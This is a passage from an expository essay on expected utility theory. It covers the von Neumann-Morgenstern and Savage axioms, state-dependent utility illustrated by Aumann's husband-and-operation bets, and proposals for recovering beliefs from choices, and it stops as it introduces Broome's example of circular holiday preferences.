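# How much a utility function can contain

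## What utility functions are defined over

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in philosophy and economics. On this account, a rational agent ranks her options by their expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each thing it might lead to by the probability of that thing, then adds up the results. A utility function assigns a number, the utility, to each of these things. The theory owes its modern form to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both books derive utilities from preferences. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, she can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

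The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but leave almost entirely open what those preferences are about. Theorists have let utility depend on the state of the world, on the options an agent turned down, on regret, on whether a slice of cake is the second largest on the plate, on the whole course of history, on what programs do when they run, and on whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. It is unclear how much of this the theory can allow before it stops constraining anyone's preferences.

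Someone about to go for a walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella. (The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), but the numbers below do not.) She has two possible acts, taking the umbrella or leaving it. Two states of the world matter to her, rain and no rain. A state is one complete way that everything she is uncertain about could turn out. An outcome is what she ends up with.

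| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable walk | miserable wet walk |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable walk | comfortable walk |

She prefers the very comfortable walk to the comfortable one, and the comfortable one to the miserable one. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. Leaving the umbrella behind is then a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, with a 70 per cent chance of the best walk and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. Her ranking doesn't settle whether this lottery is better than a guaranteed comfortable walk, because that depends on how much worse "comfortable" is than "very comfortable", and the ranking gives only the order of the outcomes.

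Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, used lotteries to measure the distances between utilities. If the walker is indifferent between a certain comfortable walk and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best walk and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, and the worst walk has utility 0 and the best has 1, then the comfortable walk must have utility 0.8. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and taking it has 0.8. So she takes it, and would do so whenever the chance of rain exceeded 20 per cent.

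### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

That calculation took for granted that the walker judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for this to be true. They need four axioms, in which A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
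- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p such that a lottery giving A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same C in the same proportions does not reverse the order.

The theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and to all the lotteries one can build from them, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ is

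EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ).

The proof uses the same idea as the walker's 80 per cent. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery serves as the outcome's utility. By independence, that lottery can replace the outcome wherever the outcome occurs as a prize. Any complicated lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst, and that chance equals the complicated lottery's expected utility. A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so a lottery with higher expected utility is preferred.

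The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying the walker's numbers by 50 and adding 10 gives the three walks utilities of 10, 50 and 60. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 45 and taking it has 50, so taking it is still better. Any function a·u + b with a positive a represents her preferences as well as u does, and no other function does so through its expected value. Utility is therefore fixed only up to a choice of scale and zero point, like temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Calling one walk five times as good as another is meaningless because that ratio changes with the scale. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from miserable to comfortable is four times the step from comfortable to very comfortable.

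The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Two walkers could rank every lottery the same way even though one loves walking and the other finds all three walks tedious.

### Savage's framework

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the agent is given the probabilities, as in a casino. Savage wanted to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. He began with a set of states and a set of outcomes, which he called "consequences". He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and assumed that the agent has preferences over all such functions. These include the constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state and so let Savage compare outcomes by comparing acts.

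Savage needed seven postulates, and most of the philosophically important assumptions are in the first four. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains these four using a horse race, which makes them fairly easy to understand.

- P1: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: a choice between two acts does not depend on states in which they give the same outcome. If a bettor would rather have $100 on horse A than on horse B, she would also rather have a bet that pays on A or C than one that pays on B or C. A win for C pays the same either way.
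- P3: the ranking of outcomes is the same whatever event occurs, leaving aside events that she treats as certain not to happen. If $100 beats nothing, it does so whichever horse wins.
- P4: which event she prefers to bet on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on A than on B for $100, she would still do so for $200.

P4 allows a theorist to infer an agent's beliefs from her bets, since a steady preference for betting on A suggests that she thinks A more likely. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that P4 is a condition for this measurement to work, not a requirement of rationality. Of the remaining postulates, P5 requires the agent to prefer some act to another, P6 requires that the states can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability, and P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

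From these Savage proved that there is a probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks acts by subjective expected utility. With finitely many states to consider, the formula for an act f is

U(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Here f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. The utility function is again unique up to scale and zero point. P is unique too, but only if we assume that the same outcome has the same utility in every state. That assumption is questionable in the example, discussed later, of a husband betting on his wife's operation.

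### Outcomes as an input

Both theorems start from a set of outcomes that the theorist supplies. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) observe in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* that Savage assumed no structure on this set. Its members need not be sums of money or quantities of anything. The set may contain every logically possible outcome, only those a modeller recognises, or only those the agent has thought of.

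Suppose a second walker loves getting soaked and ranks the three walks in the opposite order. Her preferences satisfy every axiom, as do those of a third walker, who cares only about whether her companion stays dry. A fourth ranks the walks as most people do, but takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent and leaves it at home when the chance is 60 per cent. Her preferences break the axioms. If the worst walk has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, her first choice requires a utility above 0.7 for the comfortable walk and her second requires one below 0.4. Her ranking of the walks is ordinary, but her two choices are inconsistent with each other. Expected utility theory, in Thoma's words, "merely rules out certain combinations of preferences".

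So utility need not be pleasure or self-interest. An agent may give great weight to someone else's happiness, and the description of an outcome may include the act that produced it. If she cares whether she got something by lying, then "having it by lying" and "having it honestly" can be two outcomes with different utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point to answer the objection that the theory suits only people who judge the morality of acts by their consequences.

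Savage wanted the description of an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. According to Thoma, the decision theorist James Joyce counts a description as incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome with it absent. P3 requires roughly this much detail, because it does not allow a person's ranking of outcomes to change with the state. In an example from Karni and colleagues, a person prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt when it is freezing, but prefers the shirt in a heatwave. The obvious fix is to include the weather in the outcome, so that "a fur coat in the frost" and "a fur coat in the heat" are different outcomes.

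This repair creates two problems. First, Savage's agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes, so there must be an act that gives her a fur coat in the frost in a state where it is hot. No one could perform such an act, and it is hard to see why a rational person should have an opinion about it. The more detail the theorist adds to make P3 believable, the more of these impossible acts the framework contains. Second, if there is no limit on detail, almost any pattern of choices can be made to fit the axioms. The second problem is more serious for the theory as a standard of rationality, and circular preferences show it most clearly.

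### What the axioms exclude

A utility function can be defined over many kinds of things, but it cannot represent every attitude. Continuity rules out giving one good absolute priority over another. Consider an agent who thinks no gain of money could justify any risk of killing an innocent person. Let A be the death, B the way things are now, and C the way things are now plus $10. She prefers C to B, and B to every lottery with a positive chance of A, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B, though continuity requires one. No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences, because as the chance of A shrinks, the lottery's expected utility approaches u(C) and must at some point exceed u(B).

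The usual defence of continuity is that people regularly accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain. Many people who would refuse outright to stake their life on winning $10 will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, despite the tiny chance that a car kills them. This is good evidence that few people give their own survival absolute priority over small gains, but weaker evidence that doing so would be irrational.

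According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) gave up continuity in order to formalise the precautionary principle, the idea that policy should err on the side of caution where catastrophe is possible. They use lexicographic utility, in which each option gets a list of numbers, and later entries matter only when the earlier ones tie. Stefánsson (2024) objected that the theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences in value when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025, and the matter is still in dispute. The scope of such a rule is also a problem. Nearly every act has some chance of killing someone, so if a rule ranked this chance above everything else, the other entries would rarely affect the ranking.

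Continuity allows an agent to count a death as a million or a billion times worse than some other loss, but not as infinitely worse.

Savage's axioms also rule out a utility function without an upper or lower limit. Peter Fishburn discovered this restriction, which Savage had not noticed, and Karni and colleagues call it nontrivial in some applications. To see why it holds, suppose that for every outcome there were another with twice the utility. Then there would be an act G like the gamble in the St. Petersburg paradox. A coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and the prize has utility 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the sum has no limit and G is better than any single outcome.

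A second act, G*, is the same as G except that its prize for heads on the first toss has utility 1 instead of 2. G* is also better than any single outcome. By P7, an act that is better than every outcome another act could yield is at least as good as that other act, so G* is at least as good as G. But G gives a better prize than G* with probability one half, and the same prizes otherwise, so by P2 and P3 it is strictly better than G*. These conclusions contradict each other, so the assumption of unlimited utility must be dropped.

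Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that people with St. Petersburg preferences cannot give the gamble any value that an outcome could have, and that they also violate a version of the sure-thing principle for infinitely many cases. They attribute the problem to these features of the preferences, not to infinite utility as such.

If an agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates, its utility function has an upper bound, and near that bound even a vast improvement adds almost nothing. Someone who thinks that every further year of happy life adds as much as the one before, without end, therefore cannot satisfy all the postulates. The bound restricts the shape of the utility function, and it applies equally whether the agent values years of life or stamps.

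### Two readings of utility

So far we could treat u as a summary of what an agent prefers or would choose. Savage presented it this way, and Thoma calls this view constructivist. On the view she calls realist, utility measures something in the agent's mind, nowadays usually the strength of the agent's desires. The advice to maximise expected utility means something different on each view. For a constructivist, an agent who satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on her preferences, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise. A realist can hold that someone has definite desires and beliefs but fails to choose what would best serve them.

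The theorems show that a utility function can summarize an agent's preferences, but not that it describes the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes receives a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his dispositions to choose stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

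One may reply that such a mind is impossible. Perhaps it is, but the reply rests on a claim about how desire and choice are connected, and no representation theorem contains that claim. A constructivist can shrug at the example, since she never said that u described Holmes's desires. She then owes some other account of how utility explains what he does. (Thoma mentions one candidate, that a single pair of functions makes a mass of separate preferences more intelligible.)

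The word "preference" has the same ambiguity. Many economists identify preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one thing is better or more choiceworthy than another, and use it to explain choice. Completeness looks harmless if preferences are choices, since an agent who faces two options must end up with one of them. It looks much less harmless if preferences are judgements, since somebody might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

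An agent is formally rational if her preferences fit with one another and with her beliefs, and substantively rational if what she wants is reasonable to want. The axioms are a theory of formal rationality only. The walker who loves getting soaked is formally rational, and the axioms cannot settle whether there is something wrong with wanting to be cold and wet. As Thoma notes, those who think that some ends are irrational in themselves will therefore find expected utility theory incomplete, though not necessarily false.

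A proposal to put a new kind of preference into a utility function raises three questions. Can the theory represent the preference, and if so, with what description of the outcomes? Can choices reveal it, or would an agent with quite different attitudes choose the same way? And is it rational, formally or substantively, to have it? The answer to one question need not settle the others. A real-valued utility function can't represent the preferences of an agent who will not risk an innocent life for any sum of money. Her choices can't fully reveal her attitude either. If she refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a death, her refusal is consistent with giving life either absolute priority or a very large finite weight, and so is any finite list of such refusals. Defenders and critics of lexicographic utility still disagree about whether she is rational.

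## A husband's bets and utility that depends on the state

Savage's method infers a person's beliefs from her bets. It works only if a given sum of money is worth the same to her whatever happens, which is often not the case. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the same outcome has different utilities in different states. Economists who study health insurance, for example, routinely assume that people value money differently when they are ill. State-dependence causes these economists no particular difficulty, but it is a problem for a theorist trying to infer someone's unknown probabilities from her bets.

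The best-known case comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), a private letter that the economist Jacques Drèze later made public with Savage's reply. Baccelli develops the case in detail. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. To find out, she has a decision theorist offer him bets of up to $100 on the success or failure of the operation. He has a definite opinion about her chances and maximises expected utility, but her death would change what money is worth to him.

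Baccelli stipulates what Mr Smith believes and wants, then checks whether Savage's method recovers those beliefs. In every version of the story, x dollars have a utility of x if Mrs Smith lives. The versions differ in how Mr Smith would react to her death.

| Husband | If she dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | he avoids risks | √x | 1/2 |
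| Ascetic | he renounces worldly goods | −x | 1/3 |
| Devastated | nothing matters to him | the same for every x | 1/2 |
| Downhearted | he enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 |

### Four husbands

Suppose the cautious husband can bet either on his wife's death or on some event of probability 1/10 that includes her survival, for instance that she lives and goes home within a week. Either bet pays a prize if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. Their expected utilities depend on the prize:

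| Prize | Bet on "she lives and is home within a week" | Bet on "she dies" |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1/10 × 100 = 10 | 1/2 × √100 = 5 |
| $9 | 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 | 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 |

For $100 he would rather bet on the quick recovery, and for $9 on her death. His preference switches at $25, where both bets have an expected utility of 2.5. This breaks P4, the axiom that the prize should not affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. A theorist who saw only the $100 bets would conclude that he thinks the quick recovery more likely, and one who saw only the $9 bets would conclude the opposite. He thinks her death five times as likely as the quick recovery, whatever the prize.

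This man does not seem irrational. P4 requires him to have the same attitude to risk in every state, but many sensible people would become more careful with money after losing a spouse. Bruno de Finetti pioneered measuring belief through bets, but his method works only for people who are neutral towards risk. Savage's method allows any attitude to risk, provided that each person's attitude is the same in every state.

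The ascetic husband breaks P3, which requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same whatever event occurs. He prefers a guaranteed dollar to nothing, since the dollar has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. But if his wife dies, he would rather receive nothing than the dollar. His bets still satisfy P4. To him, a bet that pays $x if an event happens is worth x times a fixed number, namely the probability that the event happens and she lives, minus the probability that it happens and she dies. So the size of the prize never changes which event he would rather bet on.

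For the event of her death, that number is −1/3, and for an impossible event it is 0. He would therefore rather bet on something impossible than on her death. If his bets revealed his beliefs, he would have to think the impossible more likely than her death, which no probability function allows. Theorists had described P3 as an "ordinal" requirement of state-independence and P4 as a "cardinal" one, which suggests that anyone who satisfies P4 also satisfies P3. The husband is a counterexample, since he satisfies P4 but not P3. Baccelli suspects that nobody had reported one before because economists have little interest in agents who want less money.

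Savage's method fails for the other two husbands, even though they satisfy all his axioms. The devastated husband wouldn't pay anything for a bet on his wife's death, because he wouldn't care about the winnings. Savage must conclude that he gives her death a probability of zero, though he thinks it as likely as not. Savage calls an event null if the agent doesn't care what she would receive if it occurred. Baccelli points out that an agent can treat an event as null because she is sure it won't happen or because nothing she could win would matter to her if it did, and that her choices are the same either way. Someone who used a local expert's bets to predict a foreign election could make the same mistake. If the expert expected a candidate to win but thought his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards, she wouldn't pay for a bet on him, and it would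 look as if she thought he had no chance.

The downhearted husband would still care about money after his wife's death, but only half as much. He thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, so a $100 bet on her survival is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and a $100 bet on her death is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. A theorist using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her survival twice as likely as her death, and would assign them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If Mrs Smith relied on those figures, she would go into surgery thinking her survival more likely than her husband does.

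The cautious and the ascetic husband break an axiom, so the theorist can at least tell that something is wrong, but the downhearted husband's bets show no sign of a problem.

### Savage's reply

According to Baccelli, Savage replied that such cases misdescribe the outcomes. Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than between sums of money, and these outcomes can have any utilities he likes. Decision theorists call this a redescription. It splits one outcome into two, so that choices which seemed to break an axiom no longer do. The ascetic husband, for instance, ranked $1 above $0 in one state and below it in another. After the redescription, he ranks "$1 and she is alive" above "$0 and she is alive", and "$1 and she is dead" below "$0 and she is dead", which is consistent.

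One of Baccelli's two complaints is that the redescription excludes state-dependent utility by construction, whereas P3 and P4 were supposed to be conditions that a person's preferences could fail to meet. Savage could answer that nothing has been lost, because the utilities of the more fully described outcomes still reflect the fact that money means less to a widower.

The other, more damaging complaint is that the new outcomes bring in impossible acts, as with the fur coat in the frost, and here the measurement of belief depends on them. One such act yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. If we keep only bets that somebody could really offer, every outcome mentions its own state, so no outcome occurs in two states, and P3 and P4 have nothing to apply to. To find out how likely Mr Smith thinks his wife's death is, we would need to hold the prize fixed and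 ask in which event he would rather receive it. But if the prize is "$50 and she is alive", he can't receive it in the event of her death. Savage's reply saves the axioms, but it measures Mr Smith's beliefs by preferences he could never express in a choice.

### Why choices do not fix probabilities

The downhearted husband is no oddity. Consider any agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms, with a probability function p and a utility function u. For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many states and that p gives each of them a positive probability. Now pick any other probability function q that also gives every state a positive probability. The expected utility of an act f is

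U(f) = Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σₛ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σₛ q(s) · vₛ(f(s)),

where vₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x).

This only multiplies and divides each term by q(s), so every act has the same expected utility as before. But the probabilities are now q, and the utility function gives the same outcome a different utility in each state. An agent with these beliefs and desires would choose exactly as the first agent does, and would satisfy P3 and P4 too.

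In the downhearted husband's case, a dollar that he receives only if his wife lives adds 1/2 to his expected utility, and a dollar that he receives only if she dies adds 1/4. From his bets on the operation, we can infer only that the first number is twice the second, so we can't use them to distinguish between several possibilities. He might think she is equally likely to live or die, and value a dollar twice as much if she lives. He might think the chance of her death is 1/3 and value a dollar equally in both cases, as we would conclude using Savage's method. He might be 90 per cent sure that she will die, and value a dollar eighteen times as much if she lives. Or he might think the chance of her death is only 10 per cent, and value a dollar four and a half times as much if she dies.

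Savage's theorem is still correct, since it makes p unique only on the assumption that utility is the same in every state. But nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that the assumption holds. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows that a theorist can set q equal to the uniform distribution and so describe all of Savage's agents as having identical beliefs, however differently they bet. A null state need not have probability zero, because the agent would make the same choices if every outcome had the same utility in that state. The only firm conclusion is that she gives positive probability to any event in which she cares what she receives.

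An agent's choices reveal more about her desires than about her beliefs. Going from u to vₛ multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same positive number, so within that state it does not change how she ranks outcomes, how she ranks the differences between them, or how averse to risk she is. Her choices reveal all this, at least for states that are not null. They do not reveal how much a given gain matters in one state compared with another. We face the same problem when we compare utilities between people. In a sense, Mr Smith with a living wife and Mr Smith as a widower are two people, and we cannot put their utilities on a common scale by watching him bet.

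The problem remains even if we start from an event that seems obviously as likely as not. Theorists who follow Ramsey look for an event such that the agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, and they give this event a probability of 1/2. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, uses an example with two currencies to show why this is not enough. Baccelli gives a version of the example in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), which works roughly as follows.

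Suppose that a euro will be worth either one dollar or two dollars next year, and that a bettor is indifferent between winning $100 in the first state and winning $100 in the second. For the sums involved, twice as much money is worth twice as much to her. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility to her in both states, each state has a probability of 1/2. But €100 is worth $100 in the first state and $200 in the second, so she values a €100 bet on the second state twice as highly as one on the first. If we assume instead that a euro has the same utility to her in both states, the probabilities must be 1/3 for the first state and 2/3 for the second.

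| | Euro worth $1 | Euro worth $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if a dollar's utility is constant | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability if a euro's utility is constant | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Her preferences are the same in both rows, and both sets of bets satisfy Savage's axioms. The probabilities we ascribe to her depend on which currency we use for the prizes. Paying her in whatever she wants to buy may well be sensible, since neither currency matters in itself, but it assumes that a basket of groceries has the same utility in both states. We can't infer this from her bets, just as we couldn't for dollars or euros. In a later paper, Seidenfeld and his colleagues called the assumption of state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

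A constructivist can reply that we need not care, and choose the simplest summary of the agent's preferences, in which utility is the same in every state. This summary predicts the agent's choices as well as any other, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to predict them, though Baccelli notes that even then it can go wrong in some strategic settings. But it doesn't help Mrs Smith, who wants to know what a surgeon thinks of her chances. In the downhearted husband's case, the simplest summary gives her the wrong probability.

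### When utility depends on the act

Utility can also vary with the act. A manager whose bonus depends on the company's profits can make high profits more likely by working harder, but she dislikes the extra work. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that an agent can influence the events on which her reward depends. How hard the manager works depends on the contract she has accepted, so the contract affects both the probability of each level of profit and the utility she gets from a given bonus. If we treat the contract as the act, her utility function is act-dependent, because the same outcome has a different utility under different acts.

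Such an agent will usually break Savage's axioms. Baccelli shows that she need not, because the change in the probabilities and the change in the utilities can cancel out. His example has three states and two acts, with the outcomes in dollars:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Act g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Take an agent with an ordinary utility function, u(x) = x, who gives the three states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. For her, f is exactly as good as a guaranteed $25 and g is exactly as good as a guaranteed $8. A second agent has different probabilities and a different utility function for each act:

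| | Probabilities of the three states | Utility of $x | Expected utility | Equivalent sum for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, first agent | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | x | 25 | $25 |
| f, second agent | 12/35, 17/35, 6/35 | √x | 5 | $25 |
| g, first agent | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | x | 8 | $8 |
| g, second agent | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | log₂ x | 3 | $8 |

For f, the second agent's calculation is 12/35 × 7 + 17/35 × 5 + 6/35 × 1 = 5, and $25 is the sum whose square root is 5. For g, it is 0 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, and 2³ = 8. If she ranks acts by the sums in the last column, she chooses f over g, as the first agent does. One can read her as the manager. When she accepts f, her efforts raise the chance of the $49 prize from 20 to about 34 per cent but make each prize less enjoyable, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

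Such constructions allow a great deal of freedom. With the square-root function, any probabilities that make the first state twice as likely as the third give f the same value of $25. Letting utility depend on the act also leaves more undetermined than letting it depend on the state, because choices no longer fix even attitudes to risk. The first agent is neutral towards risk, whereas the second agent's utility functions are the kind that normally go with an aversion to risk, and their choices don't show which description is right.

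The cancellation has to be exact, and a real manager's dislike of work would match her influence over profits that closely only by luck. So the example gives little reason to think that many people who satisfy Savage's axioms have act-dependent utilities. But it shows that the axioms don't rule such people out, which matters for some proposals for recovering beliefs.

### Proposals for recovering beliefs

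An agent's choices show how much an extra dollar in a given state adds to the agent's expected utility. This amount is the state's probability multiplied by the dollar's utility in that state, and choices alone are not enough to determine the two factors separately.

Some theorists don't separate it into probability and utility. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that dropping P4 from Savage's system gives a theory of this kind, which needs no prior probabilities. It can also describe how the agent's preferences change when she receives new information. This is enough for many economic purposes, but it means giving up on finding out what people believe, which was a large part of the attraction of Savage's theorem.

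#### Hypothetical preferences

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the utilities separately and then dividing them out. As Baccelli explains their method, Mr Smith first ranks ordinary bets, though the prizes may now be lotteries with known odds. He then ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and she has survived". The theorist states the probabilities in these lotteries, including the probability that Mr Smith's wife survives, so he can set aside his own opinion of her chances.

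Suppose we ask the downhearted husband to compare two hypothetical lotteries, and tell him that his wife has an even chance of surviving in both. The first pays him $100 if she lives and nothing if she dies. The second pays him $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. He is indifferent between them. If he takes the stated probabilities at face value, the $50 he gives up with her alive is worth as much to him as the $100 he gains with her dead, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him with her alive. We already know from his ordinary bets that a dollar adds twice as much to his expected utility if he gets it when she lives. The difference in utility fully explains this, so he must think her survival and her death equally likely, as Baccelli stipulated.

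The method requires that his two sets of preferences agree about what he wants within each state. If they do, it recovers the beliefs of the cautious, the ascetic and the downhearted husband. It only partly succeeds with the devastated husband. His hypothetical preferences show that he doesn't care about money after her death, so the theorist knows not to infer that he thinks her death impossible. But the method can't recover the probability he assigns to her death, because it would have to divide what an extra dollar in that state adds to his expected utility by the dollar's utility to him there, and both are zero.

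The drawback of Karni and Schmeidler's method is that Mr Smith must do more than compare lotteries that give his wife the same chance of survival. Karni and Philippe Mongin (2000) proved that such comparisons alone would not determine his beliefs. He must also have a preference between, say, "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed". Both outcomes are possible, but no bet would let him choose between them, because his wife is certain to live in one and certain to die in the other. The method therefore requires preferences between options that no one could choose between, although these options are at least possible, unlike those in Savage's redescription.

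This seems to me the smaller drawback, because a man can surely prefer his wife's survival to her death even if he can't choose it.

It does mean giving up the doctrine of revealed preference, which is still official in much of economics and holds that every claim about preferences must correspond to some observable pattern of choice. Baccelli argued in the same paper that any complete solution has to give up this doctrine, at least for agents who cannot affect the events they bet on.

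#### Influence over events

Drèze argued that an agent's ability to affect the events he bets on helps us measure his beliefs, even though it looks like a further obstacle. His example is an archer who bets on his own shots and may miss on purpose if a bet pays $100 when he misses.

Suppose the archer hits the target with probability 0.8 when he tries to hit it and 0.2 when he tries to miss, and that neither takes more effort than the other. Which he does depends on the bet. If we now want to ascribe different beliefs to him, we must multiply his probabilities of hitting by some number a and his probabilities of missing by some number b, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must add up to 1 both when he tries to hit and when he tries to miss:

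0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other beliefs fit his bets. Mr Smith can't influence the operation, so there is only one equation, and it has infinitely many solutions. In general, for the solution to be unique, the agent's efforts must produce as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states.

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the method can fail even when the agent believes she can affect the probability of every state. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini had written that the method works if and only if she believes this. In Baccelli's counterexample, the agent can affect the probability of all three states, but the first and third are always equally likely. We can then halve the probability of the first state, multiply that of the third by one and a half, and adjust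 the utilities to match without changing any of her choices.

He also doubts that the method measures the right thing. It reveals how likely the archer thinks a hit is if he tries to hit, and how likely he thinks it is if he tries to miss. Someone who wants to use his opinion in her own decisions may need to know what he thinks apart from his own efforts, and there may be no way to find this out. The method also assumes that effort has no downside, which is a serious restriction, as the manager's case shows. Drèze and Rustichini themselves accepted that the method is no use for the weather, and it doesn't help in Mrs Smith's case either.

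#### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

The archer's bets reveal his beliefs because he evaluates different bets with different probabilities. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli points out that an agent can do this without influencing anything. In Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory, an agent may have a set of probability functions and judge each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose a bettor puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. She evaluates a bet on rain as if the chance were 0.2, and a bet against rain as if it were 0.6. This again gives two equations, 0.2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1, whose only solution is a = b = 1.

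Choices can therefore reveal the beliefs of some agents who violate Savage's axioms but not of those who satisfy them, which is rather awkward for Savage. The problem remains unsolved for expected utility maximisers, whom many theorists regard as the model of rationality.

Even for the others, the solution depends on two assumptions. First, the way utility varies with the state must not depend on the act. If it did, we could adjust the utilities separately for each bet, and the equations would no longer constrain us. Baccelli admits that this assumption, though weaker than Savage's, is of the same kind. Second, we must be able to read the set of probability functions as a description of beliefs. The bettor may evaluate rain bets at 0.2 and 0.6 because she has no more precise opinion, or partly because she dislikes uncertainty, and a set of probabilities inferred from her choices may reflect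 both.

#### Belief as a primitive

The remaining option is to ask Mr Smith what he thinks. Some probability theorists, such as Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good, started from judgements about which of two events is more likely and did not try to derive them from preferences. Robert Nau (2001) argued that if we want to talk about a person's true probabilities at all, we have to treat them as primitive and rely on what she tells us. This reverses the procedure of Karni and Schmeidler, who obtain the utilities independently and divide by them to find the probabilities. If the downhearted husband says his wife's chances are even, we can divide by those probabilities and conclude from his bets that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives than if she dies.

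Bets were attractive because they show what a person is prepared to act on. Talk commits him to less, and a husband whose wife asks about her chances of surviving an operation has an obvious motive to exaggerate them. But his bets would have misled her too, and the downhearted husband's would have done so without his intending it. Hypothetical preferences do not remove the need for trust, because the theorist also has to learn those from what the husband says.

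## A traveller's circular choices and the description of outcomes

Savage answered the case of Mr Smith by describing the outcomes more fully. The same answer is available for an agent whose preferences run in a circle, though it threatens to leave the axioms with nothing to rule out. The philosopher John Broome gave the standard example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice is choosing how to spend his holiday. He prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and going mountaineering to staying at home. If H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering, and > for strict preference, then

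H > R > M > H.

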